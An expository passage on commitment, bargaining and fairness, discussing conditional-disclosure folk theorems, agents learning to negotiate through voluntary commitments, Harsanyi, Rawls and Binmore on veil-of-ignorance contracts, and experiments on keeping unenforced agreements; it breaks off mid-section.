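A person's choice of commitment device can communicate what they know. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure hidden in one of three places, which two people must dig up together. Each lives in a different one of these places and knows only whether the treasure is there. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two thirds of the time. Now suppose each can choose between two devices. A stubborn device commits its owner to going home. A flexible device commits its owner to going to the other person's home if that person's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it.

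Information is harder to share when the other side could misuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a division without knowing whether the second country's army is weak or strong. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would launch a surprise attack if it knew the location, but not otherwise, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. So a strong second country may keep the inspectors out, and if the first country thinks that strength is unlikely, it offers too little and the two go to war.

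Unconditional disclosure doesn't solve this problem, so Di Giovanni and Clifton add devices that disclose a party's information only to parties that have chosen the expected devices. In the example, the second country could admit inspectors only if the first has committed to a peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone. If the first country has chosen any other device, it learns nothing and faces punishment.

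They prove a folk theorem for such commitments. Parties can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each of them, knowing only its own information, at least what it could get if the others pooled their information and acted against it. This includes every outcome that is efficient ex post, once everyone's information is known. An earlier theorem, in Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), also required the payoffs to be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody would gain by misreporting its information. That is a serious restriction, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that in some bargaining problems no incentive-compatible arrangement is efficient. Conditional disclosure removes the restriction because the parties can act on verified information instead of trusting each other's reports. It therefore requires a way to verify the information,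 as well as binding commitments about how to use it. Like the original theorem, the result leaves many possible divisions.

### Experiments with learning agents

These theorems show that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will find them. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested whether artificial agents that learned by trial and error would do so. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw the others' proposals, and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. If all committed, they had to carry out the plan. Otherwise, each could act as it liked.

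In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents can reach an equilibrium in which both propose cooperation, both commit to it, and both defect if the plan fails. An agent that proposes to defect, or refuses to commit, only causes the plan to fail. The agents learned to take into account how their proposals affected the others' decisions to commit. Zhu and colleagues compared them with three alternatives:

- agents that learned independently and could not commit;
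- agents that could agree to transfer rewards to each other;
- agents with a mediator that had learned to maximize their total reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection gave each −2. The agents with voluntary commitments learned to cooperate, for a combined payoff of −2. The independent agents and those with transfers soon settled on mutual defection. The agents with a mediator came second in one version and settled on neither outcome in another.

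In another game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four squares and played for 16 steps. Each gained by advancing toward the other's end, but the other lost twice as much. Only the agents with voluntary commitments learned to stay back.

A third game was designed to make agreement difficult. In each round, an agent could gain 2 by making the other lose 1, so no plan for a single round benefited both. The agents cooperated by taking turns, but only after Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once.

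Finally, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents decided whether to contribute to a common pool, which grew by half. They agreed on a joint plan more than 99 percent of the time, and their total gains were 0.997, 1.491, 1.989 and 3.659, respectively. If each agent could contribute up to 1 and the agents shared the pool equally, the maximum gains would have been 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 5. On that assumption, the groups of two and three achieved more than 99 percent of the maximum, the group of five about 80 percent, and the group of ten about 73 percent.

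The agents in the pool experiment had some help choosing a good equilibrium. Their training penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if everyone acted independently, so they weren't learning purely from their own rewards. The games were also symmetrical, which made equal treatment an obvious way to share the gains. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what such agents would do if several efficient agreements were available and each agent preferred a different one.

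## Agreements behind a veil of ignorance, with and without enforcement

Parties who each prefer a different contract may find it easier to agree if they choose before they know which position they will hold. Suppose Ann and Ben will live under one of two contracts, U or E. Each contract has two positions, and a fair draw will decide who gets which.

| | Better place | Worse place | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
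| Contract U | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Contract E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers are utilities, measured on the same scale for Ann and Ben, and already account for any dislike of risk. If they reach no agreement, each gets 0.

Before the draw, U is worth 6 to each of them and E is worth 5, so both prefer U. After the draw, U is worth only 2 to whoever gets the worse place, and that person would rather have E. The case for signing U therefore depends on what happens if the loser of the draw tries to back out. John Harsanyi and John Rawls disagreed about which kind of contract people would sign behind a veil of ignorance, but both assumed that people would keep it.

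### Harsanyi's argument for U

Harsanyi used the veil to defend utilitarianism. As De Coninck and Van De Putte summarize his reasoning in *Original position arguments* (2024), a person who knows nothing about which place in society she will get should treat every place as equally likely and choose the society with the highest expected utility. In a society of n people, this means maximizing (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, the average utility. Everyone behind the veil makes the same calculation, so they all choose the same society. The economist William Vickrey had proposed a similar test in 1945, asking which economy a person would join if he had an equal chance of becoming any of its members.

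By this reasoning Ann and Ben both choose U, and they would do so even if the odds were somewhat against them. If p is Ann's chance of getting the better place, U is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) to her, which is more than 5 whenever p is above 3/8.

The argument requires the utilities to measure how well people's lives go. A standard objection, which *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) traces to Amartya Sen, is that they may not. In decision theory, utilities represent how a person chooses among risks, and treating them as amounts of well-being that can be added up across people requires a further assumption.

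The argument also requires the deal to survive the draw. If Ann draws the worse place, she has 2 and knows that E would have given her 5. Harsanyi supposes that a "moral commitment" holds her to the terms. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, objects that Harsanyi simply invented this source of enforcement. (An updateless agent would keep to U without one.)

### Rawls's reasons for resisting it

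Rawls called the standpoint behind the veil the original position. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, outlines the principles Rawls thought people would choose there. Everyone should have the same basic rights and liberties. Social and economic inequalities are just only if there is equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The last requirement, known as the difference principle, favors E because the worse place is worth 5 under E and 2 under U.

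One of Rawls's reasons is that people behind the veil have no reasonable basis for assigning probabilities. He thought they would instead follow the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Taken literally, this rule ranks E equally with a contract that gives 10 and 5, although switching to that contract would benefit the first person and take nothing from the second. Some of Rawls's readers therefore prefer a version that compares the next-worst outcomes when the worst are equally good.

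The draw between Ann and Ben is fair by stipulation, so they do know the odds. But Daskal thinks the dispute rests on an assumption more basic than probabilities, called continuity. If someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, continuity implies that some risk of the bad outcome is small enough to be worth taking for a chance at the good one instead of the middling one. Harsanyi pointed out that people cross roads, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small benefit. A follower of Rawls could reply that some lives are so bad that no chance of a better one justifies any risk of them. But someone who believes this about the worse place under U can't give it a utility of 2, since placing all the outcomes on one numerical scale already assumes continuity. Daskal considers rejecting continuity the most natural reply for a Rawlsian. He argues that it fails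 to support the difference principle, but allows that it may support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberty.

Daskal notes that Rawls did not recommend maximin as a general rule. Rawls later said that his argument could do without it. He thought caution made sense when outcomes above the guaranteed level were only slightly better than it and outcomes below it were intolerable. In the example, 10 is much better than the guaranteed 5, so by Rawls's conditions the case for E is incomplete.

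Rawls also held that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions. This duty explains why Ann and Ben might keep their agreement, but it doesn't give them a reason to choose E. If a fair choice behind the veil makes a contract just, then Ann has the same duty to comply with U after drawing the worse place.

His concern about the "strains of commitment" is more relevant to binding. People cannot in good faith sign an agreement they may be unable to honor. Under U, the person in the worse place must keep cooperating for a payoff of 2 while the other gets 10. Suppose this person breaks the contract with probability r, leaving both with 0. The expected value of U is then 6(1 − r), so U is better than E only if r is below 1/6. Ann could therefore accept everything Harsanyi says about rational choice and still prefer E.

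The strength of this reason depends on how people behave, and Daskal suggests that Rawls's psychological assumptions here are open to doubt. It also depends on enforcement. If a court could ensure that both comply, r would be zero and U would be worth 6 again.

### Self-enforcing agreements and the folk theorem

Binmore accepts Harsanyi's theory of rational choice but reaches a conclusion close to Rawls's. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) says that Rawls was wrong to reject standard decision theory and wrong to assume, as Harsanyi did, that people are committed to the hypothetical deal. Binmore (1989) had already raised the second objection in *Social Contract I*, which lists three difficulties with Harsanyi's model: the source of this commitment, the assumption of symmetry, and the comparisons between people's utilities.

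The complaint rests on a general rule that Binmore argues for in *Social Contract II* (1988), that theorists should not invent artificial restrictions on what people can do, or artificial powers for them. Following Schelling, he points out that announcing a commitment is different from making one. A theorist who assumes that Ann and Ben can bind themselves has to explain what enforces the commitment.

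Without external enforcement, the parties need a self-enforcing agreement. Meeting behind a veil of ignorance would not help them in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would still gain by being aggressive. This changes if they expect to play repeatedly, because each can then respond to what the other has done.

The folk theorem for repeated games, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, describes what such players can achieve. Suppose that the parties repeat a game indefinitely, care enough about the future and can observe each other's actions. Then, much as with commitment devices, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each party more than the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it is the result of some Nash equilibrium.

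The proof starts with a pattern of actions that produces the desired payoffs. Each party follows the pattern as long as the other does. If one departs from it, the other holds that party to its minimum payoff from then on. A patient party that departs loses more in later rounds than it gains at once.

With Myerson's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, two friendly parties get 30 each in every round. One that turns aggressive gets 50 once and 20 in every later round. If δ is the probability that there will be another round, being friendly is at least as good when

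30/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 20δ/(1 − δ)

which holds if δ is at least 2/3.

Punishments in real life are usually milder. Binmore observes that people who know each other well mostly withdraw a little goodwill, for example by greeting the offender less warmly or looking away. Hunter-gatherer bands first laugh at an offender, then refuse to speak to him, and expel him only if he persists. Traders in the Antwerp diamond market are an exception, since they exclude anyone they suspect of cheating.

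If Ann and Ben can each be sure of only 0 without the other's cooperation, contracts U and E both give each of them more than that minimum. If they are patient enough, they can sustain either contract. The folk theorem therefore shows how they could keep an agreement, but not which one they should make.

Binmore thinks that fairness norms evolved to solve this problem of choice. He compares them to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, since any solution is better than none. Dinner guests sharing a scarce dish seldom need to discuss who gets how much. He argues that our foraging ancestors had no leaders to settle such questions, so they needed another way to arrive at the same equilibrium. He believes the original position appeals to people because it is a stylized version of the norms they already use for this purpose.

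### How Binmore arrives at E

Binmore's argument depends on applying the same standard to the procedure for choosing a contract as to the contract itself. If nothing enforces the contract, nothing enforces the procedure either, and he assumes that people will cheat on the procedure whenever they can gain from cheating.

1. Behind the veil, they choose a contract. They then learn who has which place.
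2. Either of them can call for the bargain to be reopened. The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment published with Binmore's 2007 lecture, describes this as a right to demand a re-run of the whole exercise.
3. Suppose they chose U and Ann has the worse place. She has 2, and a new draw would be worth 6 to her, so she reopens the bargain. If Ben gets the worse place next time, he does the same. U never takes effect.
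4. This happens with any contract whose places are unequal. If they are worth a and b, with a greater than b, a new draw is worth (a + b)/2, which is always more than b.
5. Suppose they chose E. A new draw under E would give each of them 5 again. Both would rather have U if it would last, but they know that whoever lost the draw would reopen it.
6. They therefore choose the best contract that gives both places the same value, which is E.

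The right to reopen has to be unlimited. If Ann and Ben could use it only once, the second draw would be final, and U would again be worth 6 to each of them.

In the general version, people may give different weights to different people's gains. Binmore calls these weights, w₁ and w₂, social indices. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the people in the two places, and d₁ and d₂ what they would get without an agreement. With external enforcement, people behind the veil choose the utilitarian solution, which maximizes

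u₁/w₁ + u₂/w₂

Without it, they choose the egalitarian solution, which makes the weighted gains equal and as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)/w₁ = (u₂ − d₂)/w₂

If both weights are 1, U has the larger sum (12 against 10), while E has equal gains.

A larger weight hurts a person under the utilitarian formula and helps under the egalitarian one, because both formulas divide each person's payoff by their weight. If we halve the weight of the person in the worse place, from 1 to ½, the utilitarian sum becomes 10 + 4 = 14 for U and 5 + 10 = 15 for E. Utilitarians would therefore switch to E, which raises that person's payoff from 2 to 5. Under the egalitarian formula, the person in the better place must now gain twice as much as the other. If Ann and Ben can follow U for part of the time and E for the rest, the payoff in the better place rises from 5 to about 7.3, and the payoff in the worse place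 falls from 5 to about 3.6.

The maximin rule also recommends the egalitarian solution when applied to weighted gains instead of raw utilities. Binmore can therefore reach something like Rawls's conclusion without assuming that anyone is unusually cautious. He thinks Rawls would have done better to rely on the strains of commitment and take them to their logical extreme.

### What Ann and Ben lose and gain

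If Ann and Ben can't bind themselves, they each have to settle for 5 instead of an expected 6. But whoever gets the worse place ends up with 5 instead of 2. A binding agreement is one joint commitment, unlike their rival attempts to commit to taking everything, and it lets them take a gamble that is good for both in expectation.

Before the draw, both people would want to keep the power to bind themselves. Afterward, the person in the worse place would gain 3 from abolishing it, and the other would lose 5.

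Partial enforcement produces results between U and E. Suppose that anyone who reopens the bargain incurs a penalty of c, and that Ann and Ben follow U a fraction t of the time and E otherwise. The better place is then worth 5 + 5t and the worse place 5 − 3t, for an average of 5 + t. The person in the worse place would gain 4t by reopening the bargain, before the penalty, so the arrangement holds if t is at most c/4.

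| Penalty for reopening | Time under U | Better place | Worse place | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 6.25 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | All | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Nobody incurs the penalty, because nobody reopens the bargain. Each increase in the penalty, up to 4, raises the average but makes the worst-off person worse off.

The loss from lacking enforcement can be much larger than in this example. If U gave one person 100 and the other 4, it would be worth 52 to each ex ante, but Ann and Ben would still have to settle for E. Each would lose 47 in expectation, while the worst-off person would get 1 more.

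There would be no conflict, however, if they could take turns. If they swapped places every year under U, each would get an average of 6 a year, and patient people could sustain this arrangement without enforcement. There would also be no conflict if the person with 10 could pass 4 to the other without loss. The choice between U and E is difficult only when people keep their places for a long time and gains are hard to transfer, as may be the case when the places differ in health or talent.

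Binmore accepts that a government could change the result. If the state were all-powerful and benign, and enforced whatever the people had decided under fair conditions, he thinks Harsanyi's argument would give it a reason to make utilitarian decisions. But officials have interests of their own, and the argument no longer holds once we treat them as ordinary participants.

### Is the right to reopen justified?

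The absence of enforcement does not by itself give anyone a right to reopen the bargain. Suppose a real lottery has given Ben the better place under U. Ann would like another draw, but Ben would not, and nobody can force him to take part in one. She can pressure him only by refusing to cooperate, and she would then lose the 2 she has.

By the folk theorem, U can be self-enforcing once Ann and Ben have started to follow it. They could also agree to let a public lottery decide who takes which place. If each expects the other to respect the result, neither can gain by ignoring it alone. So they could in principle sign U, draw lots and abide by the outcome without any court, though whether people do keep such agreements is a separate question. To rule out this possibility, Binmore needs the loser to be able to make the winner renegotiate, in addition to the lack of an outside power.

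His argument is more convincing when the draw is imaginary, as it is in most discussions of justice. Binmore points out that someone who uses the original position knows who he is and only pretends that he might have been somebody else. If Ben tells Ann that she lost a fair draw, she can answer that there wasn't one. Both of them can see the result of a real lottery and act on it, but if the lottery is imaginary, either of them can claim a different result or ask to imagine it again. Equal terms avoid this problem because they don't depend on the result of the draw.

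Veil arguments tend to obscure the difference between real and imaginary chances. De Coninck and Van De Putte prove, roughly, that such an argument can support a rule for social choice under ignorance only if the rule disregards who gets what and in which circumstances. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and Ben 2 for certain, while another uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 10. Someone who doesn't know whether she is Ann or Ben has an even chance of 10 under either policy, but Ben has a real chance of 10 only under the second.

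An imaginary draw is a problem for Binmore too. Imagining it again would not move Ann into the better place. It could help her only if Ben accepted the result, and he needs a reason to. Ślepowroński explains Binmore's solution in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*. The "game of life" has rules that nobody can change, such as the laws of physics. Between its rounds, people can appeal to the original position in a "game of morals", whose rules bind nobody. People follow these rules only out of self-interest, because the rules help them coordinate on an equilibrium of the game of life.

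On this account, Ben lets Ann reopen the bargain because of a convention that happened to evolve in his society, and rationality alone doesn't require him to. A society where the convention was to accept the results of real lotteries could have contracts like U without external enforcement.

### Where the weights come from

The egalitarian formula can't determine a division until its weights are set. Binmore traces the weights to the family. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors animals that care about relatives in proportion to the genes they are likely to share, so a person should care about a full cousin's welfare one eighth as much as his own. Binmore suggests that people later extended their family norms to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives. In his account, culture determined how close a relative each stranger counted as, and people learned the standard by imitating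 those they admired.

This is a conjecture about prehistory, and Binmore presents parts of it as a guess. One weak point is the step from insurance to the veil. He begins with food sharing, as in vampire bats, which die after several nights without blood. A successful bat sometimes feeds an unsuccessful one, especially one that has helped it before. The bat's uncertainty is real, because it may need help tomorrow. A person in the better place under U has no such reason to help, since he will never occupy the worse one. Binmore answers that imagining oneself as somebody else is not so different from imagining oneself hungry and unlucky, and that evolution could have adapted one ability into the other. That might explain how people came to imagine being in another's place, but they would still need a reason to act on it.

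Binmore also predicts how the weights will change. He argues that social evolution will adjust them until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash bargaining solution, which he regards as a prediction of what rational people would agree to if they simply used their bargaining power. If n₁ and n₂ are the payoffs in the Nash solution, the weights end up in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = (n₂ − d₂)/(n₁ − d₁)

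Under this prediction, the worst-off person in Ann and Ben's case loses part of what they gained. If Ann and Ben can divide their time between U and E, the Nash solution maximizes (5 + 5t)(5 − 3t), where t is the share of time they follow U, so they follow U a third of the time. The better place is then worth about 6.7 and the worse place 4, and the weights are in the ratio 5 to 3. In the long run, the worst-off person gets 4, compared with 5 under equal weights.

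With these weights, enforcement no longer makes a clear difference. The utilitarian sum is 10/5 + 2/3 for U and 5/5 + 5/3 for E. Both equal 2⅔, as does the sum for any mixture of the two, so a utilitarian who used these weights would have no reason to prefer U to the Nash solution.

This result will disappoint anyone who expects fairness to protect the weak. Binmore accepts it because he thinks fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. People who share a norm can still agree quickly and avoid wasteful conflict, even if the terms reflect their relative strength.

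*On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove and colleagues, 2017) offers a rival account. In 1977, Ehud Kalai showed how bargainers might keep their gains in fixed proportions, but remarked that it was harder to say what the proportions should be. Debove and colleagues argue that these proportions emerge automatically in biological markets, where individuals can choose whom to cooperate with. Their explanation doesn't require anyone to imagine being somebody else.

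### Evidence and critics

Binmore's main evidence for the egalitarian formula comes from psychology. In experiments on sharing, people tend to judge a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to their worth, which may mean effort, need, status or something else, depending on the context. This matches his formula, with worth as the weight. But an experimenter who can choose the measure of worth after seeing the results can fit many divisions, so the match means little unless the weights can be predicted independently. Binmore recognizes this problem and uses his theory to make such predictions. For example, he predicts that people everywhere will consider it fair for a person of high status to get a smaller share than a person of low status, though the size of the difference will vary between cultures.

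He also cites hunter-gatherer societies as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari, which had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. But equal sharing does not distinguish his theory from Harsanyi's, because it also maximizes the sum of utilities if people have similar needs and each extra mouthful matters less than the one before. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, therefore avoids calling these societies egalitarian in a sense that would also cover a utilitarian society.

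In the same paper, Binmore concedes that the match between his theory and the experiments would be a coincidence unless prehistoric bands were so anarchic that two people had to police their agreements without outside help. He counts strong peer pressure as external enforcement, which would lead to utilitarian norms. Yet the foragers in his 2007 lecture do put pressure on each other. They punish people who hoard food, and if the group thinks Adam has more than his share, he can't stop Eve from taking some of it.

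A defender could say that the band has no outside enforcer, since its members punish each other only because they expect others to do the same. But Binmore says much the same about modern states, where judges and police officers are also players in the game of life. If the band's sanctions don't count as external enforcement for this reason, it is hard to see why a court's should. The contrast between U and E would then be a matter of degree, depending on how reliably others support an agreement between two people.

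Sugden doubts that people use anything like the original position in everyday life. Binmore lists who gives way in heavy traffic among the problems that fairness solves. In Sugden's experience, the driver who reaches a crossroads first goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to, and he resents those who break it because they harm him. He doesn't need to imagine a bargain or compare anybody's utilities. He thinks such rules spread because they are easy to learn and apply to many situations.

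Binmore replies that he agrees with Sugden about how social norms in general develop, but thinks that fairness norms are special and that Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something real about how they work. This restates his position more than it defends it. Le Pargneux reviews a possible compromise, called resource-rational contractualism, in which people use simple rules to approximate what they would agree on if they had time to negotiate. Sugden's rule could be one of these. Testing this idea would require finding cases where the rule and the imagined bargain give different answers, and seeing which of them people follow.

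In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2006) objects to the use of the folk theorem, arguing that its equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. This means, roughly, that the players may not return to the equilibrium after something disturbs it. The objection matters little for Ann and Ben, who are only two players, but it matters for a theory about whole societies. Gintis also denies that people are as self-regarding as Binmore assumes. In his view, evolution has given them a disposition called strong reciprocity, which leads them to cooperate with others and punish those who don't, even when this leaves them worse off. If he is right, some people would honor U after drawing the worse place, and Harsanyi's "moral commitment" would have some basis in human nature.

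In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) replies that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers but very few regularly make large ones. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. But in experiments where people decide whether to contribute to a common fund, about 90 percent contribute nothing once they have gained experience. Binmore thinks beginners follow habits that suit the repeated games of ordinary life. He gives the example of Orma villagers in East Africa who contributed generously in one such experiment. The anthropologist who ran it reported that her assistants immediately recognized it as *harambee*, the village collections for projects such as schools, in which people who fail to contribute face punishment.

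This reply works better for small stakes than for large ones. It casts doubt on whether somebody would accept 2 instead of 5 for life out of generosity alone. But it also shows that people can keep cooperating out of habit, at least for a while, when nothing enforces it. Binmore's derivation doesn't allow for people honoring the draw out of such a habit.

Ślepowroński argues that Binmore's account of evolution wouldn't justify egalitarian policies even if it were correct. Binmore warns against applying norms that evolved for small problems to large ones, yet hopes to use them for social reform. Binmore also doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, which might work better in a large society. Ślepowroński would use fairness alongside these other methods without giving any of them priority.

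The example of Ann and Ben supports his doubt. Even if people without courts would settle on E, that gives people with courts no reason to prefer it when U is worth more to each of them before the draw. They would need a moral reason, such as a special concern for whoever is worst off. Binmore claims no moral authority for any such concern, including his own. He offers reformers the practical advice that people will not accept a reform as fair if its costs and benefits seem unfair by the standards they already use, and those standards reflect the existing balance of power.

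## Keeping an agreement that nothing enforces

Binmore assumes that people will reopen any bargain that turns out badly for them. Real people may be more reliable. If Ann is disposed to keep her word even when she would gain by breaking it, and Ben can tell, he has reason to believe her promises even if no court will enforce them.

Such a disposition could matter even if the folk theorem is right about repeated games. In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi raise two problems for Binmore's approach. First, some interactions happen only once, or nearly so, and leave no later round in which to punish a breach. Second, even when an agreement would be self-enforcing, each party needs a reason to expect the other to follow it. Having agreed doesn't logically guarantee that expectation, so only experiments can show whether agreements create it.

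### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is in a person's own interest to become someone who keeps agreements. He was answering the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep a covenant when he would benefit from breaking it.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does her part in a joint plan even if she would gain more by cheating, provided that she expects the others to do theirs and that the result is reasonably fair and better for her than if nobody cooperated. She acts like a straightforward maximizer toward anyone she expects to cheat. Her cooperation therefore depends on what she expects of others, whereas McClennen's resolute chooser needs only a plan of her own.

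*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes how Gauthier compares two arguments about transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. One favors the straightforward maximizer, who can cooperate whenever that benefits her and cheat whenever cheating benefits her more. Gauthier rejects this argument and favors the constrained maximizer. He argues that if people can see who would cheat, they will rarely be willing to cooperate with a straightforward maximizer.

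Real people are only partly transparent, so it matters how well others can read them. In Binmore's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two friendly players get 2 each and two aggressive players get 1 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Being friendly therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

Suppose that a fraction r of the population is constrained. Each constrained person judges a stranger's disposition correctly with probability a, and is friendly if she judges the stranger to be constrained. The average payoffs are:

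- Constrained maximizer: a + r
- Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2r(1 − a)

If half the population is constrained and judgments are 90 percent accurate, constrained people get 1.4 and straightforward people get 1.1. At 60 percent accuracy the two figures change places. In general, the constrained disposition pays if

a > (1 + r)/(1 + 2r)

| Share of population that is constrained | Accuracy needed |
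| --- | --- |
| 10% | 92% |
| 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 68% |

The disposition to keep unenforced agreements is hardest to justify where it is rare. If people can judge with 80 percent accuracy whether others have it, adopting it benefits a person only once more than a third of the population already has it. The first people to adopt it would lose unless they dealt mainly with each other.

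Even when the disposition benefits the person who has it, critics can object that an act it leads to may be irrational, as MacAskill does about the hitchhiker who pays after reaching the city. Gauthier also wants people to follow terms they would have agreed to in an idealized bargain. Because that bargain never took place, nobody has relied on it the way they could rely on an actual promise.

### Binmore's objection

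Binmore doubts that nature has given people internal commitment mechanisms that they can convincingly display to others. He asks what evidence there is for such mechanisms, why they would be stable under evolution, and why, if they exist, nearly everyone ends up playing aggressively after about ten laboratory games of the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. He therefore accepts only external sources of commitment, such as legal contracts or the fear of ostracism.

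A defender of Gauthier can reply that constrained maximizers would stop cooperating in those experiments too. Anonymous strangers can't read each other's dispositions. If their guesses are no better than chance, a is 0.5, and the disposition gives no advantage however common it is. A constrained maximizer who has met several aggressive partners will also come to expect aggression. The decline in cooperation therefore doesn't show whether people lack the disposition or have one that these conditions suppress. But a defender who argues this way has to accept that the disposition does little for anonymous strangers, who often most need a binding commitment.

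The question about evolution is harder to answer. Straightforward maximizers gain by looking constrained, so evolution should improve their disguises as well as other people's ability to see through them. If the accuracy of detection falls below two thirds, straightforward maximizers do better even when almost everyone else is constrained, so Gauthier needs a reason to think that detection will keep up as disguises improve.

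Another reply is that people in the standard experiments usually haven't agreed to anything. Gauthier's theory concerns people who have a joint plan, so experiments in which participants first make an agreement test it more directly.

### Breaking a rule chosen behind a veil

Faillo and colleagues ran such an experiment with 332 students in Milan and Trento. Groups of four divided 60 tokens, worth 30 euros. Three members each chose to take 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth, who had no say, got the rest. In the control groups, 74 percent of the active members took 20 and fewer than 5 percent took 15.

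The other groups began by choosing a rule, before anyone knew which member would be powerless. The rule could give all four members 15 tokens each, give the active members 18 each and the powerless member 6, or give the active members 20 each and the powerless member nothing. Members voted anonymously, up to ten times, until they all chose the same rule. A group that failed to agree would have received only 3 euros per person for attending. The students knew that nothing would enforce the rule.

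All 69 groups reached agreement, and 63 chose the equal split. Each rule gives a member 15 tokens on average, so even a member who slightly dislikes risk would prefer the equal split. The result therefore doesn't show whether people behind a veil reason like Harsanyi or like Rawls.

In the groups that stayed together, about half of the active members kept to the rule once they knew their roles. In these groups, 37 percent of active members took 20 tokens, half the share in the control groups, and 46 percent took 15. An active member who kept to the equal split gave up 2.50 euros that she could have taken without penalty.

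In some sessions, Faillo and colleagues moved one active member of each group to another group after the vote. Compliance was 39 percent if only the newcomer knew what the other group had chosen, and 44 percent if both sides knew. Nearly all the groups had chosen the same rule, so the researchers conclude that people care whether the others took part in the same agreement, not just whether they endorsed the same terms. The raw differences are fairly small, but students in the mixed groups also expected less compliance from others.

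These expectations seem to explain much of the agreement's effect. Students who thought others would keep to the rule were much more likely to keep to it themselves. But they reported their expectations after choosing, so some who took 20 tokens may have excused themselves by saying everyone would. The statistical analysis found no sign of this, but it depends on assumptions about how beliefs and choices are related.

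Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone (2011), in *Contractarian Compliance and the 'Sense of Justice'*, connect such behavior to Rawls's idea that people want to comply with fair institutions when they expect others to do so. A model that Grimalda and Sacconi proposed in 2005 makes the idea precise. In a simplified form, a person's utility is

V = U + λ(1 + f₁)(1 + f₂)

- U is the person's material payoff.
- λ is the weight she gives to conforming with the agreed principle.
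- f₁ measures how far her own act conforms, from −1 (not at all) to 0 (fully).
- f₂ measures, on the same scale, how far she expects the other party to conform.

If conformity is all or nothing, someone who expects others to comply values taking 15 tokens at 15 + λ and taking 20 at 20, so she keeps to the rule if λ is more than 5. If she expects others to break it, λ is no longer added and she takes 20, however large λ is.

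In this experiment, active members got exactly what they asked for, whatever the others did, so those who took only 15 tokens gained nothing from being trustworthy. Their behavior suggests a conditional sense of fairness. Gauthier's constrained maximizer has a different motive, since she adopts her disposition because it brings her opportunities to cooperate. The experiment provides little evidence about whether such a disposition benefits the person who has it.

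Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues (2016), in *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract*, tested whether people would also keep agreements about money they had earned. In Granada, 236 students worked in pairs, encoding words as numbers. One member of each pair, chosen at random, had ten minutes and the other had six. Afterward, each member chose how to divide the pair's earnings and could ask for everything. A random draw decided whose choice took effect.

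In two versions of the experiment, the pairs had to choose a rule before learning who would get more time. About 58 percent of students agreed that each person should keep what she produced in her first six minutes, and that the pair should split whatever one of them produced in the extra four. Suppose one student encodes 40 words in six minutes and 20 more in the extra time, while the other encodes 40. Under this rule each gets credit for 50 words, compared with 60 and 40 if each keeps everything she encoded.

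Of the students who discussed the rules in an anonymous online chat, 71 percent later complied with the rule they had chosen, compared with 49 percent of those who had only exchanged proposals. In both versions, about 40 percent of students ended up applying the rule that shares the extra output, compared with 16 percent in a control version without any agreement. Students with ten minutes complied about as often as those with six, although they had more to lose under the sharing rule.

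In the control version, only 14 percent of students asked for everything. Most of the rest followed a recognizable principle, such as splitting equally or keeping what one had produced, though some may have picked whichever principle favored them. So the agreement seems to have worked partly by getting people with different ideas of fairness to apply the same one.

Both experiments show that a non-binding agreement can change behavior. But participants made their final choice only once, so the experiments don't test Binmore's point about what happens as people gain experience.

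### Temptation and the terms of a deal

A promise can be worth less than a contract with the same terms, even to people who never break promises. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, model people who always keep their word but find it unpleasant to resist temptation. Such a person accepts an informal deal only if

m(a) − γ(t) > m(c)

- m(a) is the money she gets from the deal.
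- t is the most she could gain by breaking it while the other party keeps it.
- γ(t) is her cost of resisting that temptation. It is 0 when t is 0 and rises with t.
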